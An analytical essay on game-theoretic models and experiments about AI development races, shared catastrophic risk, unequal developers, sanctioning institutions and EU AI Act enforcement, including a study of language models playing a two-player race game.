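In a short race, speed matters most. A developer caught being unsafe loses that round's sales, which are trivial next to the prize. Retaliation doesn't help much either. Han and colleagues include a conditional developer that starts out safe and then copies its rival's previous move, but by the time it responds, the rival already has the lead.

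If the race takes a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 a round, while sales are worth 4. A developer caught developing unsafely now loses something it cares about, and a conditional developer has plenty of time to respond. Safe development therefore spreads at a much wider range of risk levels.

Safe development can spread too far by the model's measure of welfare. In a long race with a setback risk of 20% and a 50% chance of detection in each round, two safe developers earn 1 a round each, and two unsafe ones earn 1.2. Imitation nevertheless favours safety, because a safe developer gets all the sales whenever its unsafe rival is caught. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in this case. Safety rules can also lower welfare in a short race. At a setback risk of 20%, two unsafe developers earn 60 a round each, and requiring both to be safe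 would reduce each one's earnings by 10.

These conclusions are weaker for frontier AI than they appear, because welfare in the model includes only the developers' own average earnings. In the short race just described, unsafe development would no longer raise total welfare if each setback also reduced outsiders' payoffs by more than about 3,300, a third of the prize.

The short-race result also depends on averaging payoffs over rounds. At a setback risk of 20%, two unsafe developers expect 4,000 each from the whole race, while two safe ones expect 5,000 each. The unsafe pair have the higher payoff per round only because they finish in 67 rounds instead of 100. Comparing payoffs per round makes sense for companies that will start another such race immediately, but not for a prize that can be won only once.

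Part of the long-race result may arise because the paper's printed earnings formulas exempt conditional developers from setbacks after they have turned unsafe. With a 10% chance of detection, conditional safety beats unsafe development at setback risks between about 25% and 50%, even though two unsafe developers would earn more than two safe ones. If conditional developers faced the same setback risk as other unsafe ones, that range would disappear.

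The case against regulation is strongest for ordinary products whose failures mainly hurt their maker. *Voluntary safety commitments* starts from the same model and also finds that punishing all unsafe conduct can lower welfare. It proposes binding commitments instead.

### A loss for one company or for all

Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the racers share the setback. In a short race this changed nothing, probably because a safe developer with an unsafe rival was already earning almost nothing and had little to lose. In a long race it made developers more willing to take risks, because safety loses part of its advantage when a safe developer no longer escapes the damage its rival causes. Han and colleagues count this as an improvement in welfare, which they again measure by what developers earn.

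Recent race experiments have used private losses rather than shared ones. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), both companies build up risk by making unsafe choices, but only the winner can suffer the setback. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who are behind tend to keep making unsafe choices.

Suppose that four companies would each lose 100 in a disaster, and that skipping a safety check gains a company 8 but raises the chance of the disaster by five percentage points. The company's own expected loss rises by only 5, so it skips the check. The four companies' combined expected loss rises by 20, so the group would be better off if the company ran the check. If all four skip it, each gains 8 and loses 20 on average.

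If the same disaster cost the careless company 400 and the others nothing, its expected loss would be 20, and it would do the check. With a shared loss, a company skips any check that costs it more than 5, although the group would benefit from every check that costs less than 20. The gap grows with the number of companies, and it is much larger if the public also suffers.

Imitators can also learn from a private loss. A company that skips the check and risks 400 of its own money ends up 12 behind the others on average, so they have reason not to copy it. When the companies share the loss, the one that skipped the check is 8 ahead whether or not the disaster happens, just as a free-rider is always ahead in a single group.

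### Whether a bigger catastrophe deters anyone

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a shared catastrophe has no deterrent effect once a race is under way. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy gets nearly all the gains, and a failure ruins both players.

Suppose, for example, that the first company to deploy gains 50 and creates a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each company 300, an expected loss of 60 each. A company that is sure its rival will deploy expects −10 if it goes first and −60 if it waits, so it deploys. If the disaster cost each company 3,000, the figures would be −550 and −600, and the company would still deploy, because it faces the same expected loss from the disaster whether it goes first or waits.

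Tan calls the conditions in which companies deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. This happens even if the companies race no harder, because a worse catastrophe gives the same choice a negative expected value in more cases.

Tan considers two remedies. If the first company had to share its gain equally, going first and waiting would both be worth −35 in the example, and neither company would have a reason to hurry. If it had to compensate its rival for the disaster, going first would be worth −70 and waiting zero. Tan accepts that compensation is hard to collect after a catastrophe that destroys the company or the courts, but argues that liability still deters beforehand, because a company can't reliably tell which failures it would survive.

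Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, a fraction g of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink as its rival's capability grows.

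Suppose that a year of development at top speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 0.6 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 0.4. Suppose also that safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If both firms race instead of keeping level with safety, each builds an extra half-year's worth of capability per year, and its profits grow faster by

(1 − g) × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1

If the leader slows down alone, it loses the growth from its own development and gets no relief from its rival's. This costs it

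(1 − g) × 0.6 = 0.3

The outcome depends on how the rate of disaster compares with these two figures. The table assumes that the rate is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety:

| Yearly chance of disaster while racing | What the two firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below about 10% | Only racing |
| About 10% to 26% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above about 26% | Pacing, but not universal racing |

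In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Once both are pacing, each continues because breaking away would start a race.

Tan's model differs from Fudenberg and Koh's mainly in what restraint can achieve. Tan's companies make one irreversible decision, and a company that waits loses the prize without preventing the disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down makes everyone safer at least until its rival catches up, and the firm in second place still makes money. Today's market, in which Anthropic and OpenAI both have large revenues, looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model. Tan's assumptions would fit better if the first company to fully automate AI research gained a lead that nobody could close.

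Fudenberg and Koh also reverse the older finding about information. In their middle range, firms can sustain pacing only if each finds out soon enough when the other breaks away. If companies keep new models hidden for a year, a firm that races in secret can gain half a year's worth of development at top speed before its rival can respond. Armstrong and colleagues found knowledge dangerous partly because the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to what a rival does. For companies that revise their plans every few months, openness about internal progress probably helps more than it harms.

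In this model, however, the leader keeps racing despite the high risk if safety has fallen far enough behind. A pause would have to last a long time before safety caught up, and existing systems would remain dangerous throughout. News that safety is behind may therefore persuade a leader to wait only if the gap is small.

### When risk and cost respond to behaviour

The race models don't show how an industry gets into a dangerous position or out of one. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, do this by changing Santos and Pacheco's game so that the risk and the cost of contributing both move. The risk r changes at the rate

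r(1 − r) × [u(1 − x) − dx]

where x is the share of contributors, u is how strongly free-riders push the risk up, and d is how strongly contributors push it down. The cost of contributing rises when there are more free-riders or when the risk is higher. In the examples, groups have eight members and need five contributors, and the cost stays between 5% and 15% of the endowment.

The state where nobody contributes is always stable, with the risk at 100% and the cost at its maximum. A lone contributor can't bring a group to five contributors, so nobody has a reason to start, and the lack of contributors keeps the risk and the cost high.

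Better outcomes can also be stable. With u at 0.7 and d at 0.3, one stable outcome has 70% of players contributing, a risk of 22% and the lowest possible cost, and about 81% of groups reach their threshold. With u at 2.5, another has 86% contributing, but the risk stays at 100% because free-riders raise it more than eight times as strongly as contributors lower it. Groups that meet the threshold are still safe. A population's starting point determines whether it reaches an outcome like these or the worst one, so Wang and colleagues suggest that even temporary subsidies could have a lasting effect.

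The players in this model create the risk but don't take that into account. They copy whoever earns more at the current risk, just as they would if the risk came from outside. The model also assumes an infinite population with many groups. If four imitators formed the only group, free-riders would always earn more than contributors, and the risk would climb to its maximum.

Four best responders would have a different problem. Suppose three of them contribute and this is enough to make the risk fall. Once the risk drops below 0.1, the cost of contributing in the earlier example, a company that looks only at the current risk has reason to stop, and the risk starts to grow again. To prevent this, a public risk estimate would have to show what the risk would be if developers stopped contributing.

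Regulators could respond to such estimates, but in this model nobody adjusts the rules as the risk changes. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists how AI development and regulation evolve together among its questions for future research.

### What a warning can change

Return to the company that gains 8 by skipping a safety check. It believed that this would add five percentage points to the chance of disaster, and now it receives convincing evidence that the true figure is ten. Its own expected loss rises from 5 to 10. Whether that is enough depends on its situation:

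| The company's situation | Gain from skipping | Expected loss it counts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else matters | 8 | 10 | Does the check |
| Skipping also raises its chance of winning a prize of 100 by ten points | 18 | 10 | Skips |
| A rival would create the same danger anyway | 8 | 0 | Skips |
| It cares only about its lead over the others | 8 | 0 | Skips |
| It must compensate the other three companies | 8 | 40 | Does the check |

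In the first row, the warning leads the company to do the check because the check costs more than the old expected loss but less than the new one. With the prize in the second row, the evidence would have to show an increase of more than 18 percentage points. In the third and fourth rows, no estimate of the danger would be high enough. In the last row, the company would have done the check without the warning, since at five points it already expected to lose 20.

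The advice to make the danger visible therefore holds for a developer that can reduce the danger by its own restraint, would bear enough of the loss, and can tolerate coming second. A warning has less effect on a developer that expects its rivals to go ahead regardless. That developer needs evidence that its rivals are holding back too, which a general statement that AI is dangerous doesn't provide.

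The content of the warning also matters. To decide whether a check that costs 8 is worthwhile, a company needs to know how much danger its next decision would add, which it can't learn from estimates of the total danger from AI. Companies that see a demonstration of what a dangerous model can do may also conclude that the prize is larger than they thought. If the evidence doubled both the expected loss and the gain from skipping the check, the company would compare a gain of 16 with an expected loss of 10 and still skip it.

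## Unequal players, and what falling behind does

In the four-company examples so far, the companies have mostly had the same endowment, cost and effect on the danger. Real developers differ in what they own, what they could lose, how close they are to the lead, and how much of the danger their work creates. Experiments on climate dilemmas show the effects of differences in wealth and exposure, and two studies from 2026 examine position in a race.

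### Unequal wealth in the laboratory

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, Communication and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change*, had 240 students play the 2008 game at its 50% risk level, again in groups of six with €40 each and a target of €120. A computer made the choices in the first three of the ten rounds. It took €2 a round from everyone in half the groups, and in the other half it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three. The unequal groups therefore entered round four with three "rich" players holding €40 each and three "poor" players holding €28 each. Half the groups of each kind could also announce non-binding pledges of how much they would give, after rounds three and seven.

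| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Rich and poor players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Inequality seems to have made groups less likely to succeed, but the evidence is thin. If it had no effect, a gap as large as five successes against two would still appear about 17% of the time. The evidence that pledges helped is somewhat stronger. Of the groups that could make pledges, 13 in 20 succeeded, compared with seven in 20 of those that couldn't, a gap that chance alone would produce about 6% of the time. Players also largely kept their pledges. After the second pledge, the unequal groups promised €32.60 on average and gave €31.80.

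After the computer's three rounds, a group still needed €84, and rich and poor players had to settle how to split it. If nobody gave anything more, a rich player could expect to end with €20 and a poor one with €14. If all six players gave another €14, a rich player would end with €26 and a poor one with €14, so the poor would gain nothing. If each rich player gave €20 and each poor player €8, everyone would end with €20, so the rich would gain nothing. Any split between these two would leave both rich and poor better off than giving nothing.

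Successful groups fully reached the second division, with rich and poor players each having given €20 on average by the end, counting the computer's rounds. In failing groups, the rich had given €16 and the poor €21. Rich players in successful groups also gave more early on, averaging €3.17 in the first free round compared with €2.06 in failing groups. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that early leadership by the rich is decisive. But they did not assign early generosity at random, so the groups with generous rich players may simply have had more cooperative members. Rich and poor players also differed on what was fair. Afterwards, 90% of the poor and 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should have given more.

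In other experiments, richer players did not make up the difference. *When fairness is not enough*, from the University of Warwick, reports that poorer players gave 40.4% of their wealth towards a group target and richer players gave 37.5%, which widened inequality within groups. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* also reports an unjust division of effort among six players who started with different sums.

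The effect of unequal wealth depends on who is more exposed to the disaster. In an experiment where poorer players also faced the greater risk, cooperation collapsed because the rich gave a smaller share of their money when they were less at risk. In another threshold game, where risk was unequal but wealth was not, the more vulnerable players gave more and cooperation did not collapse.

To see why the combination matters, suppose that two players own €60 between them and that their average risk of losing it is 50%. Each would pay at most its expected loss to remove the danger:

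| Wealth and risk of the two players | Most that each would pay | Total |
|---|---|---|
| €30 at 50%, €30 at 50% | €15 and €15 | €30 |
| €40 at 80%, €20 at 20% | €32 and €4 | €36 |
| €40 at 20%, €20 at 80% | €8 and €16 | €24 |

If averting the disaster cost €28, the players could afford it in the first two cases but would not pay enough in the third. Inequality helps when the player with the most money also has the most to lose. The largest AI developers would lose a great deal in a disaster that ended their business, but relative to everyone else they would lose much less in one that mainly hurt the public.

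### When the rich set the example

*Climate policies under wealth inequality* (Vasconcelos, Santos and colleagues, 2014), by the theorists behind the original model, divides a population of countries that copy each other's behavior into rich and poor. Contributions are higher than in a population of equals, and the rich generally give more and often make up for the poor's shortfall. This holds as long as rich and poor copy each other. If countries mostly copy others of their own class (homophily), the poor's contributions can collapse.

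Pacheco and Santos (2024), in *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality*, use the same set-up, and their figures show where the benefit comes from. Of 200 countries, 40 are rich, with an endowment of 2.5 each, and 160 are poor, with 0.625 each. Contributors give a tenth of their endowment, which is 0.25 for a rich country and 0.0625 for a poor one, and a group of six needs 0.3 to meet its target. If all six were equally wealthy, the group would need three contributors. With unequal wealth, one rich and one poor contributor are enough, giving 0.3125 together, but a group without a rich contributor needs five poor ones. Inequality thus makes the target much easier to reach with a rich contributor and much harder without one. About 74% of randomly formed groups contain at least one rich country.

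The copying rule probably accounts for much of the rest. Countries decide whom to copy by comparing total earnings, and a rich country nearly always earns more than a poor one, whatever either does. When every group succeeds, a rich contributor earns 2.25 and a poor free-rider 0.625. At the model's copying strength of 3, a poor free-rider that compares itself with the rich contributor copies it about 99% of the time, although contributing costs it 0.0625 and does not make it rich. It would copy a rich free-rider just as readily. Whether the poor contribute therefore depends on what the rich are doing and on whether the poor compare themselves with the rich at all.

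Pacheco and Santos then let the risk fall as more groups succeed. In their main example, the population settles around a mix where 83% of rich and 78% of poor countries contribute, and about 84% of groups reach the target. They describe the risk there as low, below 10%, and find it surprising that countries still contribute. But their formula sets the risk at the square root of the share of groups that fail, which comes to about 38% for that mix. This makes the result much less surprising, because they also report similar success with a fixed risk of just over 25%.

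In this model, when countries copy only others in their own class, most rich countries still contribute, but only about a quarter of poor ones do. If a tenth of the poor countries always contribute, the number of poor contributors rises from about 40 to about 135.

Following the rich helps only if the rich behave well. In *Homophily and wealth inequality shape mitigation behavior in coupled social-climate models* (2025), the rich generally have an incentive to carry on as usual. When the environment starts in a poor state, homophily can prevent catastrophe because poor countries can agree among themselves to act differently from the rich.

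The earlier result that free-riders always come out ahead in a single group holds only if the companies are equally wealthy. If one company is far richer and contributes, smaller companies may copy it even with no other group to observe. They may also copy it if it rushes ahead. AI companies probably don't follow the richest company in this way, since the first safety framework came from Anthropic and not from the richer OpenAI.

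### A two-player race

Wealth in these games is fixed before play begins, whereas in a race the players' choices decide who is ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned Han and colleagues' earlier race model into a game for paid online participants. Each participant played a company competing against one other company.

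A safe move took a player one step forward. An unsafe move took them 1.5 steps and earned 1.4 units more that round than a safe move, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each, for an average of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

Only the winner, or both players after a tie, then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The probability of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had made unsafe moves half the time faced a 30% risk.

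These are the expected earnings of players who always move the same way, next to the share of unsafe moves that people actually made from the second round on:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe | Unsafe moves by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 56% |

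Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely at 90% risk than at 60%, but participants did not. The payoffs may partly explain why. At both levels, a player choosing between these two strategies does best to match the rival, whether the rival plays safe or unsafe. The higher risk greatly lowers the payoff when both race, but racing is still the best response to a rival who races. Participants may also not have worked this out.

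The researchers added the 10% version later, and people made more unsafe moves in it. But 69% of the participants in that version were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. The risk level has no clear effect in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. Attitude to risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe moves either.

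They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. They had not planned these analyses in advance, so the results are tentative and need to be tested again. The clearest pattern was that the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.3 times as high when the rival's last move was unsafe as when it was safe. Best responders would show this pattern at the two higher risks, and it also resembles the reciprocity that people show in other repeated games.

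The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, has weaker support. When both players had just moved safely, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This estimate is barely statistically significant, and loses significance if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. For players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed, with each step ahead raising the odds of another by about a fifth. The data fit the idea that falling behind tempts careful players to stop being careful, but they don't show that trailing players are generally more reckless. Position also depends partly on earlier choices, since unsafe moves put a player ahead.

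The rules of the game may also produce some of the effect. Losers never suffer a setback, so a player with no realistic chance of catching up gains 1.4 units a round from unsafe moves and risks nothing. A trailing AI developer would be in the same position only if losing the race protected it from the consequences of its own failures. It would have no such protection if its systems could cause a disaster for everyone.

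Two-player races with private risk leave out most of what makes the four-company problem difficult. Each player has only one rival, so nobody has to wonder whether a third player would undermine an informal agreement between two. One player's unsafe moves never endanger the other, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a shared danger. Players also can't negotiate, make promises or punish each other.

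The results also raise a problem for the imitation model. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that when earnings strongly influence copying, an evolutionary version of this race predicts unsafe play 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of risk. To get close to the human figures, Fernández Domingos and Han had to lower the copying strength from 2 to 0.01 and raise the rate of random switching to 5%. At that strength, a player who sees someone earning 50 units more copies them only 62% of the time. A model with that much randomness can match an average without explaining much about why people chose as they did.

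### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, published in August 2026, tested seven language models in the two-player race, each playing against a copy of itself, and compared them with 340 of the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe moves 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was closest to the human average.

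The players differed in ways the averages don't show. The researchers sorted everyone's first five rounds into eleven typical patterns. People showed all eleven, while three cautious patterns accounted for 95% of GPT-5-nano's games. People's choices depended mostly on what the rival had just done. Claude Opus 5 responded to the risk level instead. It made unsafe moves on nearly every decision at 10% risk and on almost none at 90%, which is close to the best strategy given the payoffs. Gemini 3 Flash also played more safely as the risk rose, with its share of unsafe moves falling from 100% to 72% and then 54%. GPT-5-nano hardly responded to the risk.

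The study also ran races among three, four and five companies, which would be more relevant to frontier developers, but only with the two small OpenAI models:

| Share of unsafe moves | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of competing companies increased. The comparison is loose because the earnings in each round and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of companies.

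In these larger races, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84% and 87%. But when the instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%), probably because the copies that made the most unsafe moves had taken the lead by doing so. The description had a far larger effect than position. In the models tested this way, changing the executive from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points.

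It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension on a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and worked out expected payoffs 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may have done better or worse. Their play is weak evidence about companies, but it shows that quite different decision rules can produce the same average level of caution, and those rules would respond differently to the same policy.

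### Four unequal shares of the danger

In both race studies, a player can endanger only itself. Suppose instead that four developers share one danger, with developer A responsible for 50% of the risk, B for 30%, C for 15% and D for 5%. A developer that contributes removes its own part, and the aim is to cut the total risk by 80%.

A and B can do this together, since their parts add up to exactly 80%. Either can also block the cut alone, because the other three can remove only 50% without A and only 70% without B. C and D can't block it even together, and neither one's participation ever decides whether the target is met. An agreement among all four would be no more likely to reach the target than one between A and B, though it would look more impressive.

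If the danger disappeared only at an 80% cut, the companies' problem would be simpler than it was with four equals. Four equal companies that need three contributors must settle which one gets to free-ride. Here the shares determine which companies must contribute, and only two have to coordinate. In the market experiments by Oechssler and colleagues, pairs learned restraint but groups of four did not.

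The answer depends on how well the precautions work. Few real safeguards would remove all the danger from a developer's work, and small imperfections bring the smaller companies back in:

| Part of its own risk that each contributor removes | Smallest coalitions that cut the total by 80% | Who can block the cut alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | A and B | A or B |
| 95% | A, B and either C or D | A or B |
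| 90% | A, B and C | A, B or C |
| 82% | All four | Any of the four |
| Below 80% | None | – |

If the target is an 82% cut in total risk, the developer with a twentieth of the risk has as much power to block it as the developer with half. A less demanding target would take that power away. With precautions that remove 82% of each developer's risk, A and B could cut the total by about 66% on their own.

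Whether the companies would contribute is a separate matter. Suppose that the risk falls in proportion to the parts removed, with no threshold. A company responsible for a share s of a total risk r lowers everyone's risk by r × s when it contributes, at a cost of a fraction c of its own endowment. It gains by contributing when

r × s > c

As before, the size of the endowment drops out. With four equal companies, s is a quarter for each, which gives the earlier condition for equal steps. At a cost of 0.1, unequal shares change the outcome as follows:

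| Total risk if nobody contributes | Four equal companies | Shares of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | All contribute, no risk left | A, B and C contribute, 5% of the risk left |
| 50% | All contribute, no risk left | A and B contribute, 20% of the risk left |
| 30% | None contributes | A contributes, 50% of the risk left |
| 15% | None contributes | None contributes |

Unequal shares hurt when the risk is high, because D never has reason to contribute. They help at a moderate risk of 30%, where A would act alone but companies with equal shares would all do nothing. This assumes that A cares about its own earnings and not about its lead.

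### When the smallest is catching up

A small share of the danger may grow. Suppose the danger from D doubles every six months while the danger from C stays at 15 points, and the others want to keep the total at or below 20 points, 80% less than the original 100. Contributors again remove all of the danger they create.

| Months from now | Points that D adds | Smallest coalitions that keep the total within 20 |
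|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | A and B |
| 6 | 10 | A, B and either C or D |
| 12 | 20 | A, B and either C or D |
| 18 | 40 | A, B and D |

D is irrelevant at first but eventually can block the agreement alone. An agreement between A and B would work on the day they sign it but fail as soon as D grew at all, because C and D already use up the full 20 points. Bringing in C would keep the agreement working for a year. After that, no agreement works without D, and it no longer matters whether C joins.

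D's incentives also change. At a total risk of 90% and a cost of 0.1, D has no reason to contribute while it adds 10 points or less, because its restraint would lower the risk by at most nine percentage points. At 20 points, its restraint lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, so contributing is worth the cost. D therefore gains a reason to hold back at about the time it gains the power to block. But a company that is catching up may also give up more by stopping. If holding back cost D a fifth of its endowment instead of a tenth, it would have no reason to contribute even at 20 points.

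Waiting for D to cooperate carries a different risk, because A and B can see D getting closer while they hold back. People in the two-player race responded to a rival's unsafe moves with unsafe moves, and A and B might do the same long before D was large enough to matter to the total. An early promise from D to stop at 20 points could be worth more to them than a small contribution now.

The leaders can also make their lead last longer by slowing down instead of stopping. If a follower is L months behind and the leader develops at a fraction v of the follower's speed, the lead is gone after

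L / (1 − v) months

If a leader is six months ahead and stops completely, the follower would catch up in six months. If the leader continued at half the follower's speed, catching up would take 12 months, and at 80% of the follower's speed it would take 30 months. The formula assumes that the follower's speed doesn't depend on the leader. If the follower learns from the leader's released models, it would probably slow down when the leader released fewer, and the lead would last longer.

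### How unequal the developers are

Figures Parekh collected in November 2026 suggest that the two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are closer in size than A and B. Anthropic accounts for 54% of the money the two have committed to computing power and 54% of their combined revenue. If they were responsible for 80% of the danger in roughly equal parts, either could block an 80% cut. A rule that bound only the larger company would achieve about half as much as one that bound both.

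Commitments to buy computing power are plans, though, and money is a poor measure of danger. A developer with weak safeguards may create far more risk per unit of computing power than a careful one. If D had 5% of the computing power but ten times the others' risk per unit, it would account for 50 of 145 points of risk, or about 34%. An 80% cut would then require A, B and D, so any of the three could block it. Nobody has measured such shares for real developers. A government deciding which companies an agreement must include would need to know how capable each company's models are and how well the company controls them, neither of which can be read from a ranking by size.

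The same uncertainty affects the gap between American and Chinese developers. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, which makes Chinese developers look like D in the example, a small part of today's danger that could become a large one. None of the twelve developers that METR counted as having a safety framework is Chinese. An agreement among the American leaders could still remove most of the danger at first, if their models account for most of it. How long the agreement's effect would last depends less on the present size of the gap than on how fast it closes once the leaders slow down, which is why Amodei argues that a lead limits how far democracies can slow.

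## Sanctions by local institutions and by regulators of a few firms

An agreement between the leading developers is fragile if a company can leave it without penalty, and a smaller rival may never join. Fines can make leaving or staying out more expensive. The evolutionary modellers advise having many local institutions impose these fines rather than one global institution. They base this advice on a model in which the players themselves decide whether to pay for enforcement.

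### Players who pay for enforcement

Vasconcelos and colleagues add a third strategy, the punisher, to the collective-risk dilemma. A punisher contributes to the common target and also pays a small tax to an institution that fines free-riders. The institution works only if enough players pay the tax, so a punisher's tax can be wasted.

In their main example, 100 players form groups of four, and a group is safe if three of its members contribute. With an endowment of 1, contributing costs 0.1, the tax is 0.03 and the fine is 0.3. At a risk of 20%, the players can expect to end with:

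| Player | Group reaches the threshold | Group misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Free-rider, no working institution | 1 | 0.8 |
| Free-rider who pays a fine | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Contributor | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Punisher | 0.87 | 0.67 |

Where the institution works, a punisher earns 0.17 more than a free-rider in the same group. But a punisher always earns 0.03 less than an ordinary contributor, who benefits from enforcement without paying for it.

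A global institution needs 25 punishers among the 100 players, and then fines every free-rider. A local institution needs the same proportion of its own group, which is one punisher in four, and fines only that group's free-riders. The share of groups that reach their threshold is:

| Risk | One global institution | Local institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05% | 56.6% |
| 50% | 95.3% | 97.6% |

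Without fines, contributing can spread in groups like these only if the risk is above about 23%. At a risk of 20%, groups need enforcement to succeed, and only enforcement by the local institutions works. At 50%, most groups would succeed without any institution. In *Cooperation Dynamics of Polycentric Climate Governance*, Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2015) again found several sanctioning institutions more efficient than a single global one.

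### Why the global institution collapses

If the global institution has exactly 25 punishers and one stops paying, every fine in the population disappears at once. At a risk of 20%, free-riders then earn more than contributors whatever the mix of strategies, and contributing dies out. The population stays in that state until enough players happen to become punishers again, which is rare.

With local institutions, losing one punisher hardly matters. A free-rider's chance of sharing a group with at least one punisher is 59% when 25 of the 100 players are punishers and 57% when 24 are. Thirteen punishers would be enough to make free-riding earn less on average than contributing, even if missing the threshold carried no risk. Enforcement can start in a few groups and spread, because groups that fine free-riders also tend to reach their threshold. This raises their members' average earnings, and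 other players copy those who earn more.

Punishers still lose ground to contributors under either arrangement, but slowly. At the model's copying strength of 5, a punisher that compares itself with a contributor switches about 54% of the time, compared with about 46% for the reverse. Random changes of strategy also bring in new punishers. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of institution is robust to free-riding, which helps explain why local institutions leave more than 40% of groups below their threshold.

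Rewards do better than fines in a later version of the model. *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same numbers but lets the institution pay contributors instead of imposing fines. At a risk of 20%, local institutions that only gave rewards brought 99.87% of groups to their threshold. However, the model doesn't limit the institution's budget, so if all four members of a group receive the full reward of 0.3, one member's tax of 0.03 pays for rewards worth 1.2. When the size of the payments depended on how many players funded them, rewards still beat fines, but the improvement was smaller. A government that wanted to pay frontier developers to be careful would have to fund those payments.

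### One danger and one market

When four developers face one danger, the group is the whole population, so a local institution is the same as a global one. Vasconcelos and colleagues note in their supplement that their local system becomes a single global institution as groups grow to the size of the population. The comparison between 0.05% and 56.6% therefore gives no reason to prefer local or global institutions for these companies.

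Fines themselves are still useful. Everyone in a single group faces the same risk, so free-riders normally end up ahead of contributors by the amount a contribution costs. A fine can reverse this because only free-riders pay it. With a fine of 0.3 and a contribution cost of 0.1, contributors earn 0.2 more than free-riders at any level of risk, so even companies that copy their most successful rival have reason to contribute.

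The model's explanation for the global institution's collapse also doesn't apply to AI regulators. In the model, enforcement ends when players stop paying for it. A state regulator is funded by taxes, and no AI company can close it by withholding its share. A regulator can lose its budget or its political support, but the model doesn't include either possibility, so it can't show whether one regulator would be more vulnerable to such losses than several.

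The argument fails most clearly in assuming that each jurisdiction bears only its own losses. Suppose that each of five jurisdictions has an independent 90% chance of preventing its own developers from causing a disaster. If each suffers only from its own failures, it is safe 90% of the time. If a disaster caused by one developer reaches everybody, all five are safe only when none of them fails, which happens 59% of the time. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached outside organisations over the internet, which operates across borders.

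Governments can still try different rules and learn from each other's results. One can require outside audits, another incident reports, and a third can copy whichever finds more problems. This works for results that differ from place to place, such as how many faults the auditors found. It works badly if governments judge success by investment or growth. When all jurisdictions share the same danger, a lax one is exactly as safe as a strict one and may be richer, so it looks like the one to copy.

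Unlike the model's groups, jurisdictions also don't divide the companies between them. The same few developers sell almost everywhere, so a regulator far from their headquarters can still threaten them with a fine or the loss of a market. The European Union is the first large test of such threats.

### The European AI Act

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control and offensive cyber capabilities among the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address. According to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026), officials can demand technical records, examine models, question staff and order changes.

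They can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported. For the leading developers the limit is 3%, since €15 million is the higher figure only when turnover is below €500 million. The rules apply to foreign companies too. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own".

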